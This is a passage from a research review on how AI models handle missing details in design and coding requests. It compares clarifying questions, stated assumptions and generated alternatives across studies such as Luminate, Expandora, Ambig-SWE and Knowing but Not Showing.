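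Kobalczyk and colleagues treat all designs as equally likely, because a model's estimate of what is usual may not match what a particular user wants. Their method has the model generate a sample of possible solutions and several candidate questions. It then works out what the answer to each question would be for each solution, and asks the question that splits the sample most evenly. They tested this on a game in which the model had to identify an animal using ten yes-or-no questions. The score depended on where the right animal came in the model's list of ten guesses, with 10 for first place and 0 if it was missing. GPT-3.5 averaged 6.2 with this method and 4.9 when left to pick the most informative question on its own. Weighting the animals by the model's own probabilities lowered the score to 4.1. That result may not carry over to furniture, because the researchers picked the animals themselves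 and included unusual ones such as a pangolin and a manta ray, whereas people who want tables often do want the usual kind.

They also tested the method on programming tasks, where each question was a proposed test case, such as whether a function should return a certain value for a certain input. The simulated user answered by running a correct program. After four questions, 85.6% of GPT-3.5's programs passed a set of hidden tests, compared with 70.8% when the model chose its questions without the calculation. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, improved only from 79.6% to 81.5%, though it gained more on a harder set of tasks (from 62.9% to 75.3%). These models are old, and newer ones may ask good questions without the method.

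The calculation also ignores how much each answer matters. Questions about the colour of a shelf's screws and the load it must hold both gain one bit if they split the possible designs evenly in two, but a wrong guess about the load could make the shelf collapse. The method allows for a penalty for each question, which Kobalczyk and colleagues held constant in their experiments, but it has no term for the harm from a wrong guess.

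### Asking people about pictures

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, by Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), defines the value of a question as the quality of the best result the model can expect to produce after hearing the answer, minus the quality of the best result it can expect to produce now. If someone wants a picture of a family at breakfast, the model could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. The second question is probably more valuable if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

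The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to ask questions before writing the prompt for an image generator. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and had another model write a natural request from the rest. A simulated user knew the full description but answered only what the model asked. The reward was the share of hidden details that ended up in the model's final prompt. Every hidden detail counted equally, so the model wasn't rewarded for asking about the most important ones first. When the researchers weighted the details by estimated importance instead, the scores were almost the same.

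Training made the model better at asking about hidden details but no better at guessing them. On 78 new descriptions, with one question allowed per hidden detail, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% after. With no questions allowed, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% after. When the trained model could decide when to stop asking, it asked too few questions and recovered fewer details.

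The researchers then tested the model on 76 people. Each person completed three rounds with the untrained model and three with the trained one. In each round, they looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a picture like it, and answered up to 15 questions, one at a time, stopping whenever they wanted. The image generator then produced one picture.

People answered an average of 2.8 questions per round with the trained model and 4.9 with the untrained one. They also finished sooner, in 440 seconds instead of 534, although the conversations contained more words (267 against 195). The pictures came out closer to the photograph. With the trained model, the final picture scored 0.016 higher than one made from the person's first request, on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. With the untrained model, it scored 0.0085 higher. Both improvements are small, and the study didn't measure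 whether people liked the pictures better. It compared good questions with poor ones, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better still by correcting a quick draft.

In the study, participants answered a median of three questions per round, even though they knew that a bonus depended on their results. This suggests that if a model asks ten questions about a table, users may answer only about three.

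### When the model could find the answer itself

A model doesn't need to ask about a missing detail when the answer is already available, as it often is in software, where the model can read the existing code. *Ambig-SWE*, by Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), tested six models on 500 real reports of bugs and missing features. A model had to change the program so that a set of tests passed. GPT-4o shortened each report to convey the general problem but not the details needed to fix it. The models worked from the full report, from the shortened report alone, or from the shortened report with instructions to question a simulated user who had the full one.

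Asking questions helped every model, raising performance by up to 74% over the shortened report alone. But no model did as well with questions as with the full report.

The benefit was smaller for a stronger model. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 39.6% of the tasks when it asked questions, about 80% as many as with full reports. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, solved 41.8%, only 61% as many as with full reports. These figures imply that Sonnet 4 was much better than Sonnet 3.5 when it had all the information (about 69% against 50%) but hardly better when it had to ask for some of it.

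Part of the reason is that Sonnet 4 made up for missing details by searching the code and trying several fixes, so questions had less to add. This gives some support to letting a capable model get on with the work. However, Sonnet 4 still did far worse than with the full report, so it either never requested or never used a lot of useful information. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that current training doesn't teach models to adapt to what users tell them. The evidence for a general trend is thin, because it rests mainly on two models from one company, both now old, and because the researchers saved money by running Sonnet 4 without questions on only 100 of the 500 tasks.

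The two Sonnet models usually explored the code first and then asked about what they couldn't find there. Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder, an openly available model, asked roughly six, including some it could have answered by reading the code, and solved a similar share of tasks (46%). A model designing a table should likewise calculate the length of the legs itself and ask only about things that the user alone knows.

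In these runs, the instructions required the models to ask questions. When the instructions only permitted questions, most models were poor at telling a shortened report from a full one. Sonnet 4 did best, with 89% correct under the strongest encouragement to ask, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked.

### When there is no correct answer to find

In all these experiments, a correct answer existed before the conversation began. ProCAD had a reference shape, the programming tasks had tests, and the people who described pictures had a photograph in front of them. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, similarly gave a simulated user a fixed list of goals in five kinds of planning problem and had language models work out the goals the request left out. Asking questions greatly improved the results in some of the five but not all, so a fixed target doesn't guarantee that asking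 will help.

Assuming a fixed target is reasonable for the fridge bracket, because the holes are 43 mm apart, nothing said in the conversation changes that, and the owner can check. It is also reasonable for a part that must fit an existing machine, or a bug report whose author has seen the error message.

But someone who wants a hallway lamp may have no clear idea what it should look like. If the model asks whether the shade should be paper or brass, they may say "brass" only because they were asked to choose. That commits them before they have seen either lamp, and a model that treats the answer as a requirement won't show them a paper one.

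The information-gain calculation doesn't reveal this problem. Suppose the buyer of the dining table has no preferences yet and answers all three questions at random. Each answer still counts as one bit, and after three answers a single table remains. If the buyer was equally likely to prefer any of the eight tables after seeing them all, there is a 7/8 chance that the answers have ruled out their favourite. In a system like ProCAD, the coding agent can't distinguish a casual "round" from a firm requirement either, because it receives only the rewritten description, where the two look the same.

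Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had a stable target, and that people who delegate design work may have uncertain or changing preferences. They call for further experiments on such people. None of the studies above tested whether a question makes someone settle on an option too early, so that worry is so far based on argument rather than evidence.

Defenders of asking first can reply that a draft made without asking also commits the user, whereas a question about the shade at least shows them that they have a choice. Pranav M R and colleagues similarly argue that questions give people a say in decisions the model would otherwise make for them. They also note that participants left details out of their requests even though they could look at the photograph throughout, and that good questions helped bring those details out. This is good evidence that questions help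 people notice what they have failed to mention, but weaker evidence that questions help people work out what they want, since the photograph had already settled that.

A model can also ask questions that an undecided person can answer. The lamp's buyer may not know which material they prefer, but they probably know how high the ceiling is, whether children run through the hallway, and how much they can spend. These questions have correct answers even though the design doesn't, and the answers rule out unsuitable lamps without making the buyer choose a style.

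For matters of taste, the model could accept "I don't know yet" as an answer and leave the choice open. Kobalczyk and colleagues mention that people sometimes answer this way, but leave such answers out of their calculations for simplicity. Accepting these answers would show which gaps the user can fill in words and which they may be able to fill only by comparing examples.

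## The case for showing several alternatives

The buyer of the hallway lamp can't say whether the shade should be paper or brass, but might know at once on seeing both. People who want models to show alternatives think many users are in this position and need to see which features could vary. A single draft doesn't show this, and a single question mentions only one such feature, and only in words.

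*Luminate* (Suh, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with the example of a user who asks a model for a story about a rabbit. The model makes the rabbit curious and adventurous, but the user dislikes this and asks for a shy rabbit. They now know that the rabbit's personality can vary, but they may go on to change the plot and the setting without considering a third personality. Asking for five stories at once may not help much either, since all five could be alike in the ways that matter to the user.

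### Three tables that differ only in colour

Suppose a user asks for a dining table and a model responds with three pictures of the same four-legged oak table, stained light brown, dark brown and black. The user can choose a colour, but the pictures show only one value for each of the five gaps counted earlier. If each gap has four sensible values, the user has seen five of the 20. Three tables that differed in all five respects would show 15 of the 20 in the same number of pictures.

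Designs that differ in structure could show even more. The model might draw one table with four legs, one with a central pedestal and one on two trestles. This reveals a choice missing from the count of 1,024 designs, which covered only four-legged tables. The choice affects how people can use the table, since a pedestal leaves the corners free for chairs and trestles come apart when the owner moves house. It also changes which other gaps exist. A pedestal table has no legs to set in from the edge, but someone has to decide how wide its base should be.

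The model has good reason to show different structures first, because the user can easily change the colour at the end, while replacing four legs with a pedestal means redesigning most of the table. But if the pictures also vary in material and thickness, and the user prefers a thick pine table on a pedestal to a thin steel one on trestles, the model can't tell whether the thickness, the material or the base decided it. It could keep the material and thickness the same in the first three pictures, and vary them once the user has picked a base.

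### How Luminate varies its answers

Suh and colleagues built a writing tool, also called Luminate, that works out what could vary before it writes anything. It used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4, and works like this:

1. The user types a request, such as a poem about the ocean. The model lists several *dimensions* on which poems could differ, and some values for each. For example, the style could be a haiku, a sonnet or free verse, and the narrator could speak in the first or third person.
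2. The software picks one value at random from each dimension, such as a haiku in the first person. It repeats this for every poem it is going to request.
3. It sends each combination to the model separately, together with the original request.
4. It displays the finished poems as dots. The user can choose one or two dimensions as axes, and the dots then line up by value, with all the sombre poems in one column, for instance.

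Users can zoom in from the dots to titles, summaries and full texts, or ask for more poems like a particular one. They can also add their own dimension, and Luminate rewrites the existing poems to fit it.

In the user study, Luminate allowed up to five dimensions with eight values each and three more with five levels each. That makes up to 8^5 × 5^3 = 4,096,000 combinations, of which Luminate wrote 40 per request. This tiny share covers individual values well but covers pairs of values less well. If style has eight values, the chance that a given one, such as the sonnet, appears in none of the 40 texts is (7/8)^40, or about 0.5%. If mood also has eight values, the chance that no text combines a given style with a given mood, such as a sombre sonnet, is (63/64)^40, or about 53%.

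Fourteen professional writers, all of whom had used ChatGPT, tried Luminate for up to 25 minutes on tasks such as short stories and marketing copy. On average they wrote 4.3 requests and looked at 13.8 responses. All 14 agreed that the tool helped them discover new content and the dimensions helped them reflect on what mattered for their task. One writer said the tool had made them think about the level of empathy in an email, which they had never considered. Ten preferred Luminate to ChatGPT for creative writing. Eight of the writers then used it for about two weeks and still preferred it for brainstorming.

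These opinions are encouraging, but the study had no comparison group. The writers compared Luminate with their memories of ChatGPT, and nobody assessed what they wrote. They arranged the responses by dimension only 1.8 times on average, and at least one writer never did. Perhaps they benefited more from having many texts to look at than from the dimensions.

### Expandora: more exploration, but no clear gain in creativity

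In *Expandora*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) developed a similar tool for pictures and did compare it with ChatGPT. They first watched six design students and graduates use image generators to design a mascot. The participants struggled to tell the generators which parts of a picture to vary. One wanted clouds of different shapes in the same drawing style, but found no way to ask for this.

In Expandora, the user selects the part of the prompt that should vary, chooses between adding detail and replacing it, and sets how unusual the suggestions should be. OpenAI's GPT-4o then writes 200 versions of that part, half of them conventional and half inventive. The software keeps the versions that are about as close in meaning to the original as the user wanted. It sorts these into four groups of similar versions and shows the most typical one from each group, so that the four suggestions aren't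 near copies. The suggestions appear as branches of a diagram, and the user can return to any earlier branch and continue from there.

Eight people with design experience spent 25 minutes with Expandora and 25 minutes with ChatGPT, designing mascots for a music festival and a research laboratory.

| | Expandora | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts tried | 30.9 | 14.0 |
| Average similarity between a person's prompts (lower means more varied) | 0.476 | 0.666 |
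| Satisfaction with the exploration (out of 7) | 6.13 | 5.25 |
| Able to express the desired direction accurately (out of 7) | 4.13 | 5.86 |

All four differences were statistically significant. Participants' ratings of workload, creativity support and fixation on particular ideas did not differ significantly between the tools. Seven of the eight participants preferred Expandora for exploring diverse ideas, but only five preferred it for creative exploration overall. They said it helped them branch out but not settle on a design, and many moved from one variation to the next without reaching a conclusion.

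The number of prompts somewhat overstates Expandora's advantage, because the software writes prompts for its users. Choi and colleagues also didn't have anyone judge the mascots, so the study shows that people explored more widely but not that they made better designs.

### People who made several designs before getting feedback

An older experiment did measure the quality of the results. Dow, Glassco and colleagues (2010), in *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy*, had 33 people, none of them professional designers, design a web advertisement for a magazine. Each person made five prototypes and a final version. For every prototype, the experimenter chose three comments from a fixed list. Everyone had the same amount of time, and only the timing of the comments differed. The *serial* group received comments after each prototype.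 The *parallel* group received comments after making the first three prototypes, and again after making the other two.

The researchers ran the final advertisements on MySpace for 15 days. During the first five days, when both groups' advertisements appeared about equally often, the parallel group's advertisements received 44 clicks from 79,800 appearances and the serial group's received 26 from 79,658. Over the whole campaign the gap was narrower, with 445 clicks per million appearances for the parallel group and 398 for the serial group. One likely reason is that MySpace showed successful advertisements more often, so the weak ones in each group had less effect on the totals. Seven magazine editors and advertising professionals, who didn't know which group had made which advertisement, rated the parallel group's work 24.4 out of 50 on average and the serial group's 21.7. The researchers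 found these differences statistically significant, but they are modest and the number of clicks was small.

Independent raters also found the parallel group's designs more varied. One person in the serial group said they found a good idea early and more or less stuck with it. Eight of the 17 people in that group saw the comments as negative, compared with none of the 16 in the parallel group, though both groups received the same kind of comments.

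But the people whose designs varied most did not get more clicks or higher ratings, and participants with design experience produced less varied work that performed better. Variety alone therefore doesn't explain why the parallel group did well. Dow and colleagues suggest that people in that group learned more by comparing comments on several designs side by side, and that they were less attached to any one of them. If comparison made the difference, seeing three tables drawn by a language model should help users too, though it will help less if people learned mainly from making the designs themselves. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

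In *Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design* (2022), Murphy, Floresca and colleagues ran a later test with physical prototypes. They point out that Dow's parallel group still revised its work after expert feedback, so it was not working purely in parallel. They add that an earlier experiment by Dow, in which people built containers to protect a falling egg, found no difference between the two ways of working, probably because small flaws such as loose tape decided the outcome. In the new experiment, inexperienced engineers competed to build the best device and learned only from their own tests. Those who worked in parallel built more successful designs, explored more widely and became more confident. Yet participants seemed largely unaware of these benefits, which suggests that users may not think to ask a model for alternatives even when alternatives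 would help.

### Which gaps call for alternatives

A user may leave out a detail because they don't care about it, forgot to mention it, or haven't decided. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to classify 198 papers, each describing an interactive AI system for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design. It records how each system fills in missing details and the assumptions about the user built into its design.

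| What the system assumes about the user | How it closes the gap | Example for the dining table |
|---|---|---|
| Any reasonable value will do | Fills in a default that the user can edit, shows sliders, or makes a guess and revises it as evidence arrives | A slider for the thickness of the top |
| The user has an answer but hasn't expressed it | Proposes an interpretation to confirm or correct, offers a short list, accepts an example, or asks targeted questions | The user uploads a photo of a table they like |
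| The user has no answer yet, but would accept some options and reject others | Asks open-ended questions, generates candidates, or lets the user explore interactively | Pictures of legs, a pedestal and trestles |

Sliders combine a draft with alternatives. One animation tool in the review finds the quantities the user's prompt leaves open and gives each a slider with a default value and limits. For the table, a slider from 2 to 5 cm that starts at 3 cm would show the user that the thickness can vary, which values are workable and what the model has assumed. A user who doesn't want to choose a thickness can leave the slider at its default.

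Another approach is to attach a confidence level to each guess. A system called GUM observes what a person does on their computer, infers what they want, assigns each inference a confidence level, and revises the inferences as it observes more. Similarly, a model might start with 60% confidence that the table should be oak and raise that figure when the user mentions oak chairs. This works only if the interaction lasts long enough for such evidence to turn up.

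In interactive exploration, each choice affects the next set of options. ImaginationVellum, a tool for early visual ideas, lets designers arrange sketches and images on a canvas and generates new pictures based on where they draw. Designers don't have to know what they want at the start, because their preferences build up over several rounds.

Ram and colleagues found that systems very often show something and wait for a reaction, even when users already know what they want. Alternatives suit those users poorly, because the owner of the broken fridge bracket can't find the right hole spacing by looking at three pictures. But the review classifies systems by the assumptions built into their designs, and doesn't test which method gives users the better result.

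### Multiple-choice questions in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can offer alternatives while it works. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the model uses a tool called AskUserQuestion when a task has several valid approaches. If a user wants help choosing the technology for a mobile app, for instance, the model might ask whether the app should work across platforms or be native to one. The model writes the questions and the possible answers, and can ask one to four questions at a time, with two to four options each. One round could therefore settle at most four of the dining table's five gaps.

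Most of these options are short text, so the user still has to imagine the result. If developers switch on previews, the model adds a visual mock-up where a comparison would help, as with page layouts or colour schemes. Anthropic also advises developers to add an "Other" choice where users can type their own answer, because the model's options won't always include what they want.

The documentation doesn't describe any way to mark one option as recommended. The model could still write "recommended" in an option's label, and some other coding tools instruct their models to do this. Such a label shows users which value the model would have chosen by itself, but it may also influence their choice.

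### The model also chooses what varies

Critics can object that any feature the alternatives share is still a choice the model made without telling the user. A user who sees three tables with different bases but fixed tops would not learn from them that a top could extend for guests. Ram and colleagues call this *candidate steering*, meaning that a different set of options would have led the user to want something different.

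Luminate sometimes generated unhelpful dimensions. When a writer asked what the world thinks of Peruvian food, one dimension was gender, which the writer did not find useful. Another dimension, creativity, kept appearing with levels from least to most, although writers rarely want a less creative text. Users can ignore dimensions like these, but they are much less likely to notice when a useful one is missing.

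Defenders can reply that drafts and questions have the same problem. A draft fixes every dimension at one value, and a model that asks questions decides which gaps to raise. When a tool lists its dimensions, the user can at least inspect the list and add to it. One writer working on a story about Tom Sawyer as a time traveller added "future" to Luminate's time periods and got new versions set in the future. Luminate also picks combinations at random, so the model's idea of a typical poem has less influence on which ones the user sees.

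This reply works well for users who know the subject well enough to notice an omission. A novice who has never seen an extending table won't add that dimension to the list. The studies of Luminate and Expandora didn't measure how often people overlooked something because the tool hadn't listed it, so we don't know how much a visible list helps.

### The effort of comparing

More alternatives also take more effort to compare. Forty texts of up to 150 words each could take about 25 minutes to read at 240 words per minute, which is as long as writers had for their whole task in the Luminate study. Several of those writers found 40 responses overwhelming.

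Xu, Ma and Chen (2026), in *OOPrompt*, report a similar trade-off for a tool that splits a request into separate properties. Users can edit these properties, and the tool can suggest other wordings for them. In a test with eight people, the tool supported vague and exploratory tasks better than ordinary prompting, but it also added steps and delays and interrupted the flow of the conversation.

A simple calculation suggests that a few alternatives provide most of the benefit. Suppose that the user's liking for each design is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others. The best of n designs then scores n/(n + 1) on average, which is 0.5 for one design, 0.75 for three, 0.8 for four and 0.98 for 40. Adding one more design to a set of n raises the expected best score by

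1 / ((n + 1)(n + 2)).

If the effort of looking at a design counts as a loss of 0.02 on the same scale, a sixth design is worth showing (it adds 0.024) but a seventh isn't (it adds 0.018). Two of the writers who tried Luminate similarly suggested showing a few simple responses first, then offering more once users have a better idea of what they need.

The calculation assumes that the designs differ in ways the user cares about. If the user hardly cares about a table's colour, the best of three tables that differ only in colour will be barely better than a single draft. It also assumes that people can judge a design by looking at it. That is reasonable for a lampshade, but the user can't tell from pictures of three shelves which one will hold their books.

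## Whether models notice missing details, and why they rarely mention them

A model must notice that a request leaves the thickness of a table top open before it can ask about the thickness, state it as an assumption or deliberately vary it across three pictures. Two studies from 2026 tested whether models notice such omissions, though in requests for information rather than designs. They suggest that models can often spot a gap when told to look for one, but seldom mention it otherwise.

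### Recognizing ambiguity without asking about it

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which human annotators had labelled ambiguous. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played the part in 1982, 1999 and 2014. The experiment had three parts:

1. The models answered the questions, and the researchers checked the answers.
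2. The models saw the same questions again and judged only whether each was ambiguous.
3. Another model, GPT-5-nano, labelled each response from the first part according to whether it contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

The table gives the results for six of the models.

| Model | Ambiguous questions it judged ambiguous | Clear questions it judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions on which it asked for clarification |
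|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |

GPT-4.1 recognized about three-quarters of the ambiguous questions when it had to judge whether questions were ambiguous, but it asked for clarification on about two of the 575 when it had to answer them.

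However, the models were much worse at recognizing ambiguity than the first column suggests. GPT-4.1 also called half of the clear questions ambiguous, and Qwen2.5-14B used the label almost equally often for clear and ambiguous questions. If these models had asked for clarification whenever they judged a question ambiguous, they would often have asked users about questions that were already clear. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked for clarification most often, did so slightly more on clear questions (5.4%) than on ambiguous ones (4.9%).

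The experiment probably also overstates how rarely the models mentioned missing details. In the first part, the researchers told the models to answer directly, which discourages questions. The labels also had no category for a stated assumption. A response that named the actress "in the 1982 film" would count as a plain answer, even though it tells the user which film the model assumed. All ten models were old when the paper appeared.

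Su and Cardie then repeated the tests with relevant Wikipedia passages added to each question. On average, accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. But the models asked for clarification even less often. On ambiguous questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, and Haiku's from 4.9% to 2.4%. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treated the passages as a sign that the question could be answered. However, a passage that names an actress in the 1982 film doesn't show that the user meant that film.

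Something similar could happen if a user attached a furniture catalogue to a request for a table. The model could copy a plausible thickness from the catalogue, but the catalogue wouldn't show which one the user wants. Other attachments, such as existing code, can supply the missing detail. The model has to determine whether an attachment shows what the user wants or only offers plausible options.

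### Agents that asked, assumed or noticed nothing

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, published in October 2026, studies three deep research agents, which search for sources and write a report, and includes a category for stated assumptions. The researchers first had three junior scientists use one of these agents for two weeks and rewrite each query until they were satisfied with the answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query contained information missing from the first. The scientists had most often left out the scope of the question, such as the period or population (45% of the 176), followed by a precise technical term (37%) and a preference about the answer (33%).

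The researchers then had a model remove these kinds of details from complete queries in three existing test sets. They sorted the agents' responses by whether the agent asked the user for clarification, stated an assumption and continued, or showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. The table covers the largest test set, ResearchQA, with all three kinds of detail removed.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | No recognition |
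|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |

Results on a second test set were similar, with 73% to 86% of responses showing no recognition that details were missing. Stated assumptions were much more common on the third set, appearing in 51% of DR Tulu's responses, 33% of GPT-5.4's and 18% of Tongyi's. GPT-5.4 also asked for clarification more often when more details were missing. On ResearchQA, it asked in 1.7% of cases where only the scope was missing.

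The researchers looked for signs of recognition in the agent's reasoning and answer, but didn't ask it directly whether the query was complete. Su and Cardie's results suggest that some agents would have said no if asked. So "no recognition" doesn't mean that an agent was unable to notice the gap.

The missing details made the answers much less useful. The researchers scored each answer by how well it covered what the complete query had asked for. On ResearchQA, DR Tulu's average score fell from 0.79 to 0.29 out of 1, and the other two agents also lost 60% to 65% of their scores. Losses on the other test sets ranged from 26% to 53%. The cited sources still supported the agents' claims about as often as they had with the complete queries.

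One query, for example, was about using an inhaled drug to control bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the query left out the surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood from their lungs, and its score halved. A user could check every citation in such a report without discovering that it was about the wrong patients.

Agents that stated an assumption generally lost more of their score than agents that noticed nothing. The researchers suggest that agents noticed mainly the gaps hardest to fill correctly. No user was there to object to a wrong assumption, so the comparison doesn't measure how much it helps to tell users about an assumption.

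### What this means for design requests

In both studies, some questions were complete and others weren't, but almost every design request leaves something open. A model that labelled every request for a table as under-specified would nearly always be right, but the label wouldn't help anyone. A design model needs to identify which gaps matter, and neither study tested this.

The tendency to go ahead without comment seems to carry over. In the software tests, Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions when its instructions allowed but did not require them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overlooked one of the two details missing from the L-shaped block request.

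Models may find missing details in a design request harder to notice than ambiguity in a question. Su and Cardie compared the reasons that models and people gave for calling a question ambiguous. The models pointed too often to names shared by several people or things, and too rarely to missing scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", where the answer could be a continent or a single battlefield. A design request that leaves out a thickness is more like a question with missing scope, because no word in the request has two meanings.

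### Why training may discourage questions

In the 2024 paper *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues proposed that models rarely mention missing details because of how developers train them. Developers often ask annotators to choose the best of several replies to a request, then train the model to produce replies like the chosen ones. The annotators usually judge only the next reply, before the user has responded to it.

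The broken fridge bracket shows how annotators' ratings can train a model to guess. Suppose the model can reply either with a finished bracket whose holes are 40 mm apart or with a question about the distance between the holes. An annotator who doesn't own the fridge can't tell that 40 mm is wrong. They may well give the finished bracket 7 out of 10, because it looks complete, and the question 3 out of 10, because it contains no bracket.

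Suppose the annotator sees one more turn. The user who received a bracket immediately prints it, and it doesn't fit, so the annotator gives that conversation 2 out of 10. The user who was asked a question answers "43 mm" and receives a bracket that fits, so that conversation gets 9. The model's first replies are the same as before, but these ratings would train it to ask.

Herlihy and colleagues express this difference through what the training tries to maximize. Standard training maximizes the expected value of

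U(goal, request, reply),

where U measures how useful the reply is to someone with that goal. For a conversation with one question, it should instead maximize the expected value of

U(goal, request, first reply, user's answer, final reply).

They also suggest that annotators and users want different things. For instance, annotators may prefer long answers that cover every possibility, but users have to read them.

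In one experiment, GPT-4 received requests for film recommendations from simulated users with up to four requirements each. When a request mentioned at most one requirement, GPT-4's recommendations met more of the user's requirements if it asked questions first, but it usually recommended films immediately. Telling it to ask about important missing factors improved its recommendations for these requests, although it often asked more than three questions. A vaguer instruction to consider whether it had enough information hardly changed its behaviour. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) similarly reports that simple changes to the prompt can alter how models balance keeping conversations short against finding out what the user wants.

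These results show that models can ask more questions than they do. Herlihy and colleagues conjecture that annotators' ratings caused models to ask so few, but they didn't retrain a model to test this.

### Training on the conversation that follows

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, did retrain models, using factual questions that people had interpreted in different ways. Their method works like this:

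1. A model writes several possible clarifying questions in response to the original question.
2. Simulated users, one for each accepted answer, respond to each clarifying question.
3. The model gives each simulated user a final answer.
4. The researchers rank the clarifying questions by how many of these users received the answer they expected, and train the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones.

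For comparison, they ranked the clarifying questions with a reward model, a program trained on millions of ratings of single replies. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which are higher when a system gives more of the expected answers and fewer others.

| Original model | Answers directly | Asks, trained on examples only | Asks, then trained on single-reply ratings | Asks, then trained on final answers |
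|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Training on final answers beat training on single-reply ratings by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Every system in the last three columns always asked a question, so the comparison shows that single-reply ratings are poor at picking out good questions. It doesn't test whether these ratings make models answer when they should ask.

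Another version of the method, which let the model choose between asking and answering, worked less well. The Llama 2 model asked a clarifying question about 56% of the time and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when the researchers randomly picked which questions it should ask about, at the same overall rate. Its choices matched people's judgments of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. The training did help it identify when its direct answer would be correct (61.9% against 55.4%).

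The simulated users may also have helped the models too much. Asking for clarification raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 even on clear questions. Each simulated user knew the correct answer, and the researchers discarded responses that contained it, but the remaining responses could still have included hints. Someone who wants a table can't hint at a correct design in this way.

The tests in both studies also favour asking questions, because the conversation ends as soon as the model answers or makes a recommendation. The user can't correct it by saying, for example, "I meant the 1999 film". If corrections are quick, asking first should lose some of its advantage, which is consistent with the argument for offering a draft.

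Newer work tries to teach models which questions are worth asking. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a small model to ask questions about software tasks, rewarding those that affect the result and that users can realistically answer. The model matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions, though a language model judged the results.

However, rewarding whole conversations doesn't reliably teach a model to keep asking. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), models had to work out which of several things a user was referring to. On cases that needed two or three questions, a model trained with the ArCHer method did worse than one that had only imitated good examples, and most of its mistakes there came from answering too early. When two questions were necessary, the ArCHer model asked the right number 64.7% of the time, compared with 89.1% for the imitation model. In one run with another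 method, GRPO, the model gradually stopped asking a second question.

### How often coding agents ask in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on about 500,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. According to Cosmic, a software company, Claude Code asked questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

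These rates are much higher than those in Su and Cardie's tests, but they cover a different kind of work, and not every pause concerned a gap in the request. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons why Claude Code stopped:

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
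| To request passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the first and third reasons, which make up 48% of the total, clearly involve decisions the user had left open. The report doesn't include a count of the decisions Claude Code made without asking, so readers can't tell what share of the gaps users were told about. Anthropic also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

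Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. This fits the idea that training affects how often models ask, but the report doesn't compare Claude with a version that lacks that training.

### Do users prefer models that don't ask?

Perhaps models rarely mention missing details because users prefer it that way. In July 2026, Thariq, a developer on the Claude Code team, wrote in an online forum that users had complained about questions holding up long jobs. He had changed the question tool in response, but other users objected, so he made the change optional. One user, who said they really liked the question tool, described leaving Claude Code to work for hours and returning to find it had stopped early on to ask something. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that people's views of questions depend partly on whether they are there to answer.

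*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment with 180 people. Participants were more satisfied with a model that asked clarifying questions than with one that didn't, and felt that it understood them better. The tasks were everyday decisions, so the result may not apply to jobs that run for hours without supervision.

Annotators' ratings can't settle the matter, because annotators may not have firm preferences either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often make up an opinion when asked for one. In its analysis, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm on 18.6% of prompts. Those ratings were of harm, but an annotator with no bracket to replace may rate a clarifying question about the bracket's holes just as arbitrarily.

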